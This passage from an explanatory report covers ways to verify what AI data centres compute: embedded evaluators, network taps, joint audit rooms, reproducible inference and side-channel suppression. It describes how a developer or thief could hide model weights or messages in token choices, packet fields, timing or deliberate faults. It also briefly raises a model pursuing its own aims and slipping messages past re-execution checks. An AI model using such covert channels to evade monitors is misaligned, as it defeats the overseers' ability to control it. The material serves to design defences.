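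METR may not see customers' data, legally privileged documents or the architecture of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears leaks of the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, though the company says it generally tries to share such details when the stakes justify it. Secrecy also limited the Gemini pilot, in which AVERI could not read all of Google's code. A TEE does not solve this problem, because somebody still has to know what the hidden code does.

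OpenAI signed assessment agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. The assessors receive model checkpoints, source code, training data and conversations with staff as each assessment requires. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months, studying whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. It will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information from them, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

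In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the programme falls short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention the pledge. The criticism seems fair on the published terms, since access that depends on the needs of one assessment is narrower than an employee's. That access could still expand, because OpenAI describes these agreements as a first phase.

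Both companies choose their own examiners. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for its work, although the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. METR and Apollo look more independent, but either company could end the arrangement, which no law requires.

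The pledges also don't give governments a right to test. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, reports that Anthropic declined to let the UK AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, which worried people in the British government, according to the *Financial Times*. Even a protocol that hides the weights perfectly doesn't help an inspectorate if the developer refuses the test.

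Embedded evaluators can discover things that an audit in a TEE cannot, such as a second model that the company never submitted for testing, or staff who disagree with the official account. But they work with the company's equipment and records, and they need its permission to publish some of what they hear. Apollo may not use information from conversations with employees unless it can establish that information independently or OpenAI formally confirms it.

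The two methods could support each other. An evaluator with METR's access could watch the company compute the hash of a finished model, attend the audit, and later compare the hash with the one on the servers that handle customer requests. Anthropic's rule about architecture need not prevent this, because the hash reveals nothing about how the model works.

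## Network taps and a joint audit room: verification that does not rely on the owner's chips

Evaluators based inside a company can read documents and question staff, but they cannot follow what thousands of GPUs are doing. They also cannot rely on the GPUs' own reports if the company may have tampered with the chips that sign them. Several proposals therefore look for evidence on the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. The owner gains little from a computation until its result leaves the building. An inspectorate with a record of all outgoing traffic can pick any part of it and ask the developer which permitted computation produced it.

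Cankaya's draft describes a complete system of this kind. Simple devices record evidence all the time, and more powerful computers later examine small random samples of it. Confidential data never leave the site, even in encrypted form. The equipment should cost less than 10 per cent of the AI hardware, ideally less than 1 per cent. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes the device on the cable in more detail, and *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* outlines a similar architecture with a plan for a prototype. All three are designs, and the device on the cable has run only as a software simulation, at about 39 megabits per second. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) instead proposes new hardware that seals each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with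 a second processor that can check everything passing in and out.

### One request, from the cable to the verdict

Suppose the 10,000 GPUs at the example site serve customers, and one customer asks the model to summarise a contract. The GPUs work in pods of a few hundred and can exchange data freely within a pod, but every link out of a pod passes through a network tap, a device that copies the traffic. Taps are ordinary equipment. Cankaya mentions that Deutsche Börse, the German stock exchange operator, used 60 devices in Frankfurt to record trading traffic for legal audits.

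1. The request arrives encrypted. The developer's gateway decrypts it and sends it through the tap to a pod.
2. The model writes the summary, and the tokens go back through the same tap, often one at a time, each in a wrapper of about 200 bytes.
3. The tap computes a hash for each group of packets, the small parcels in which networks carry data. It does not interpret them, so it treats the summary, file transfers and administrators' commands alike.
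4. The tap sends the inspectorate the hashes and nothing else. Each side notes when a hash arrives, because a timestamp from the tap could hide a message in its last digits.
5. The developer keeps the data behind the hashes and lists which hashes belong to which job.

Months later, the inspectorate picks some hashes at random and sends them to a sealed audit room inside the data centre. The developer has to supply the matching data and settings needed to repeat the work. Computers belonging to each side check that the data produce the recorded hashes, run the declared model on the contract again, and compare the result with the summary that left the site. They also check that the model was approved and that nobody used it for a forbidden purpose. If both sides' computers produce the same verdict, it leaves the room. When nothing is wrong, the verdict can be just a list of the hashes that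 passed.

If the developer cannot produce data that match a hash, it fails the audit. If the repeated computation gives a different summary, the two sides investigate, because the developer may have misreported the model or its settings, or some equipment may have malfunctioned. If the computers disagree with each other, no verdict leaves the room and an investigation begins, so the developer's computer can't block an unfavourable verdict unnoticed.

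The two sides have to agree how much traffic each hash covers. In an example from Cankaya and colleagues, each hash covers 150 packets and each packet carries one token. If one answer has 120 tokens and the next has 70, the first hash covers all of the first answer and 30 tokens of the second. If the inspectorate picks this hash, the developer must supply both requests, and the audit room must regenerate exactly those 150 packets. Larger groups mean fewer hashes to store but more computing to repeat, up to a month's worth if one hash covers a whole month.

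Very small groups of tokens would also endanger the developer's secrets. If a hash covered a single token in a standard wrapper, the inspectorate could hash every token in the model's vocabulary in the same wrapper and see which one matched. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that one specialised chip, working for a month, could guess any meaningful text of fewer than about seven tokens, so they recommend at least ten tokens per hash.

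Storage looks affordable. In their deliberately pessimistic estimate, 100,000 GPUs would send out 1,260 petabytes a year, which would fit on hard disks costing about €22.5 million. The example site would need a tenth as much storage, costing about €2.25 million, compared with $300 million for its GPUs. The estimate covers only bare disks for one copy, but packaging the tokens more efficiently could shrink the data by orders of magnitude.

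Baker and colleagues warn that storing users' conversations for inspectors could compromise confidentiality. Apple promises that its private cloud service deletes each request after answering it, and a developer could not make that promise at a site with these taps. Cankaya would let the developer regenerate data instead of storing it, but the developer would still need the customer's question to regenerate the answer.

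### Why neither side needs the other's processors

The tap handles the developer's secrets, but the inspectorate has to rely on the hashes it produces. Designers of nuclear information barriers faced the same conflict and looked for one device that both sides could trust. In this design, each side uses its own device to check the other's, and they need to share only simple optical parts.

One of these parts is a splitter, which in its simplest form is a set of glass fibres fused together so that light entering one comes out of several. It contains no electronics, so either side can check it under a microscope. A splitter on the cable that carries the hashes gives the developer an exact copy of what the inspectorate receives. The developer computes the same hashes from its own record of the traffic and compares them with the copy. If the tap had added anything secret, the two would differ.

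The light itself could still carry a message, for example through tiny changes in timing or wavelength. The developer therefore puts its own relay on the cable. The relay turns the light into an electrical signal and sends it out again as new light, at times the tap cannot control. The inspectorate must check that the relay doesn't alter the hashes, so another splitter returns a copy of the relay's output to the tap for comparison.

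The inspectorate's choice of samples enters the audit room through a one-way link, with a laser only at the sending end and a detector only at the receiving end. The developer can also use splitters to check for signals travelling in the wrong direction. If checking an optical part properly would destroy it, inspectors can swap it for a spare and take the original to a laboratory.

Inside the audit room, Cankaya wants at least three small groups of computers, one trusted by the developer, one by the inspectorate and one by a third party. Each group receives the same inputs, and splitters let all of them compare the outputs. An intruder would have to make every group give the same false verdict, so the groups should share as little hardware and software as possible. Aircraft and railway systems compare redundant computers in a similar way, though usually to catch faults rather than attackers.

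Repeating a large model's work quickly takes powerful GPUs, which the inspectorate may not trust either. It can control the GPUs from a small, simple computer that it trusts. The small computer sends them the model and the contract but withholds the summary that the developer claims the model wrote, so a tampered GPU cannot copy the expected answer and has to do the work. The small computer then compares the result with the claimed summary. The inspectorate could therefore use ordinary commercial GPUs, even from a maker in the rival's country.

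Even a few leaked bits could matter in the audit room, where the inspectorate's computers handle weights and customers' data. A computer could leak one bit by deliberately breaking down if, for example, the model had a certain feature. Ten such breakdowns would reveal as much as the ten yes-or-no answers about plutonium described earlier. The two sides therefore need to agree how many faults to tolerate before investigating. The room may need only three server racks, so guards can watch it much more closely than a whole data centre. Cankaya leaves open how to install and power the machines securely, and whether every site needs its own room.

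### Results hidden in permitted traffic

A developer could hide the results of forbidden work in traffic that looks normal, for example by encoding a message in packet header fields that can hold arbitrary values. The device designed by Cankaya and colleagues overwrites these fields with random numbers. Whoever chose those numbers could also use them to send messages, so the developer and the inspectorate both contribute. Each publishes a commitment to a number, then both reveal their numbers, and the device writes a 1 wherever the bits differ and a 0 wherever they match. As long as one side chose at random, the other cannot control the result. The device also sends packets in a fixed order and on a fixed schedule, so their timing carries much less information.

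A developer could hide much more data in the model's answers. A language model usually picks each token partly at random, so the developer could choose among plausible tokens to encode a message. With a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens, each token can carry up to 17 bits. But the random choices come from a number called the seed, and a checker who knows the seed can repeat them.

Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues developed this check in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) against a thief who has taken over a company's servers and smuggles out its model weights in the model's answers. They explain that companies can limit other uploads but cannot easily limit the text that customers pay for. In their test on a model with 30 billion parameters, the check left less than 0.5 per cent of the capacity for hiding data in the answers. Cankaya and colleagues convert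 this to about 0.1 bits per token.

*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* generalises this reasoning by measuring how well a permitted computation predicts each token that left the site. A token with predicted probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of unexplained information, which is one bit at 50 per cent and about 0.014 bits at 99 per cent. The inspectorate can then limit the total unexplained information without requiring every token to match exactly.

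The table applies such limits to the example site, assuming 2,000 tokens per second from each GPU and a developer that controls every answer.

| Hiding place | Most that could leave | Time to send a one-terabyte model |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that nobody checks | 340 megabits a second | 6.5 hours |
| Answers checked with a tolerance for small differences | 2 megabits a second | 46 days |
| Answers cut short by faked hardware failures | About 60 bits a day | Hundreds of millions of years |

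The last row assumes the failure rate Meta reported when training Llama 3, or about five failures a day at this site. Each failure could signal up to 13 bits through the point where the answer breaks off. The middle row is the worrying one because a secretly trained model could still leave the site within seven weeks. The audit room has to repeat computations more exactly to prevent this.

### Why repeated computations differ

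Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, 1,004 rounds to 1,000, and adding the other 4 leaves 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. A GPU adds thousands of numbers in groups, and the grouping depends on the chip, the software and how many requests it handles together. The differences are tiny, but they can occasionally make the model choose a different word, and the rest of the answer may then change.

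Baker and colleagues therefore warn that an inspectorate may fail to reproduce even an honest developer's work. Cankaya thinks a log of five facts would solve this for models that serve customers:

- the type of chip
- the exact weights
- the software versions
- how the developer divided the work among chips
- the number of requests in each batch

Only the batch size changes from moment to moment, and one whole number per step records it. The audit room can then use the same type of chip or reproduce that chip's order of additions in software.

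*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* reports that two widely used programs for running models give repeatable results without slower settings, provided the checker has this information and the software avoids operations whose order depends on which part of the chip finishes first. Cankaya has shown exact imitation for a model with 4 billion parameters, using software not yet optimised for speed. The imitation can run slower than the original, by an amount that depends mainly on how many samples the inspectorate wants to check.

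A commenter on Cankaya's draft objected that exact repetition requires every component to behave predictably, including other companies' libraries, and that any update could break it. The commenter argued that this would burden honest and dishonest developers alike and give both a reason to move their work to unmonitored machines. Cankaya replied that repeatable results are already normal under fixed conditions, citing the Chinese developer DeepSeek, whose published software gives the same result whatever the batch size. The commenter conceded the point for running models but not for training them.

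### Checking one hour of training

In the earlier example of a training record, 1,000 GPUs saved a checkpoint every hour for thirty days. To check the hour between checkpoints 411 and 412, computers in the audit room would load checkpoint 411, the training program, and the data the developer says it used next, in the order it says it used them. They would repeat the hour's training and hash the result. If the training can be repeated exactly, the hash should match the developer's commitment to checkpoint 412. If it can't, the computers have to compare the weights themselves and allow a small difference, which the developer might exploit.

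Each checkpoint must include the weights and everything else the next step needs, such as the running averages that many training methods keep. Committed checkpoints partly answer the commenter's further objection that spot checks take a lot of compute because each training step depends on all the earlier ones. The audit room can start at hour 411 without repeating the 410 hours before it. But repeating that one hour still takes 1,000 GPU-hours. An audit room with 72 GPUs of the same speed would need about 14 hours for it, and could check about 50 of the 720 segments in a month.

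Rerunning a segment also shows how much computing it needs. The forger described earlier claimed that bad software had kept its GPUs below 4 per cent of their peak speed. In an audit room, the forger would have to hand over that software, and the inspectorate could time it.

The inspectorate could also measure the energy used by the repeated work and compare it with the site's power readings. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute* (2026) concludes that no verifier can do this today. The inspectorate would measure the work on its own computers, which may use a different amount of energy per operation from the monitored ones. Without a reliable comparison, the taps limit what can leave a pod, but considerable uncertainty remains about what ran inside it.

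Taps for training are also harder to build. Because the GPUs exchange so much data, the inspectorate would have to enclose the whole cluster as one unit or tap much faster links inside it. Cankaya suggests copying random samples of the traffic on those links, and engineers are still testing whether splitters work at such speeds. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* proposes protocols that would avoid much of this difficulty at sites that only serve customers. It argues that inference naturally has a property, compartmentalisation, that the training of leading models necessarily lacks. The protocols check that a data centre's work has this property.

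### Leaks that go around the cable

All of this assumes that data can leave only through the tapped cables. A state could hide a transmitter inside a server, or use the server's own parts as one. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) surveyed such leaks, known as side channels, in *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026). The survey cites experiments that sent 100,000 bits a second by radio through a concrete wall using only ordinary memory chips, and 17 million bits a second as vibrations through a steel plate. Power cables, cooling water and hidden optical fibres could carry data too.

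MIRI's survey does not try to stop every leak. Its target is a few kilobits a second, at which a model with 70 billion parameters would take more than three years to leave. The capacity of a channel is

C = B × log₂(1 + S/N)

where B is the width of the frequency band, S is the strength of the signal and N is the strength of the noise. To hold a band one gigahertz wide to one kilobit a second, the signal has to be about 1.4 million times weaker than the noise. The inspectorate can weaken the signal with a metal enclosure around each pod and add noise with a jammer. Because it controls the jammer, it can subtract the known noise from its own sensors' readings and still hear a hidden transmitter. Filters on the power cables, breaks in metal pipes and unannounced searches for hidden devices would deal with other routes.

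MIRI's survey estimates that the parts would cost less than 1 per cent of the monitored cluster, or under $3 million for the example site if the cluster's cost counts only its GPUs. The estimate comes from three weeks of reading, and nobody has built the defences together. It leaves out guards, inspections and installation, which could easily cost more than the parts.

A leak of five kilobits a second could carry about 100 words of plain text a second. That is a tiny fraction of what the site sends its customers, so it could not support a secret commercial service. But it would be plenty for a small team using an approved model for a forbidden purpose, such as planning cyberattacks. Cankaya regards this kind of violation as the hardest to catch.

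If the model itself is forbidden, wiping the pod's memory would help. The inspectorate fills the memory with random data that cannot be compressed, leaving no room for a hidden model, then checks that the data is still there by requesting random pieces of it under a time limit. Cankaya expects this to take tens of minutes for a pod's working memory and hours for its disks. Tests are at an early stage, and nobody appears to have shown that a timed challenge over the network can tell one server's memory from its neighbour's.

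### False alarms, linked sites and guards

Cankaya published the draft to invite corrections, and commenters offered several. One asked whether the system would have to forbid training that spans several data centres, because the sites exchange enormous amounts of data over links that are hard to guard. Cankaya agreed that this is difficult but expects such training to become less necessary as data centres grow. If a developer insisted on it, the inspectorate could copy traffic from fibres between the sites, chosen at random so that the developer could not predict which ones.

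Others thought false alarms would weaken deterrence. Checking whether a model is on an approved list only requires matching hashes, but deciding whether someone used it to prepare a fraud takes judgement. Cankaya would give that task to AI inspectors inside the audit room, and expects the system to screen millions of jobs a day. If the inspectors wrongly flagged one job in a thousand, every million jobs would produce 1,000 false alarms. A cheating developer could pass off alarms about its real violations as false ones until the inspectorate stopped taking alarms seriously.

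Cankaya's procedure for handling innocent faults, described earlier, does not specify a tolerable error rate. The objection is strongest against rules about how people use AI. An agreement that only restricted which models may run could rely almost entirely on exact checks, but it would not address the misuse of approved models.

Another objection was that deterrence works on a government that fears exposure, but a model pursuing its own aims might not care. If the model hid a message in its answers, the traffic would still pass re-execution, because the declared model did produce those answers.

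The proposals also need people at the site. Someone has to make sure that no cable bypasses the taps, that the enclosures stay closed and that nobody carries out a disk. Guards could do this without understanding how an AI chip works, so their job would be easier than the chip inspections described earlier. But the host government would have to admit them to every monitored data centre. When a commenter pointed out that the taps do nothing about secret sites, Cankaya agreed and called the problem more political than technical.
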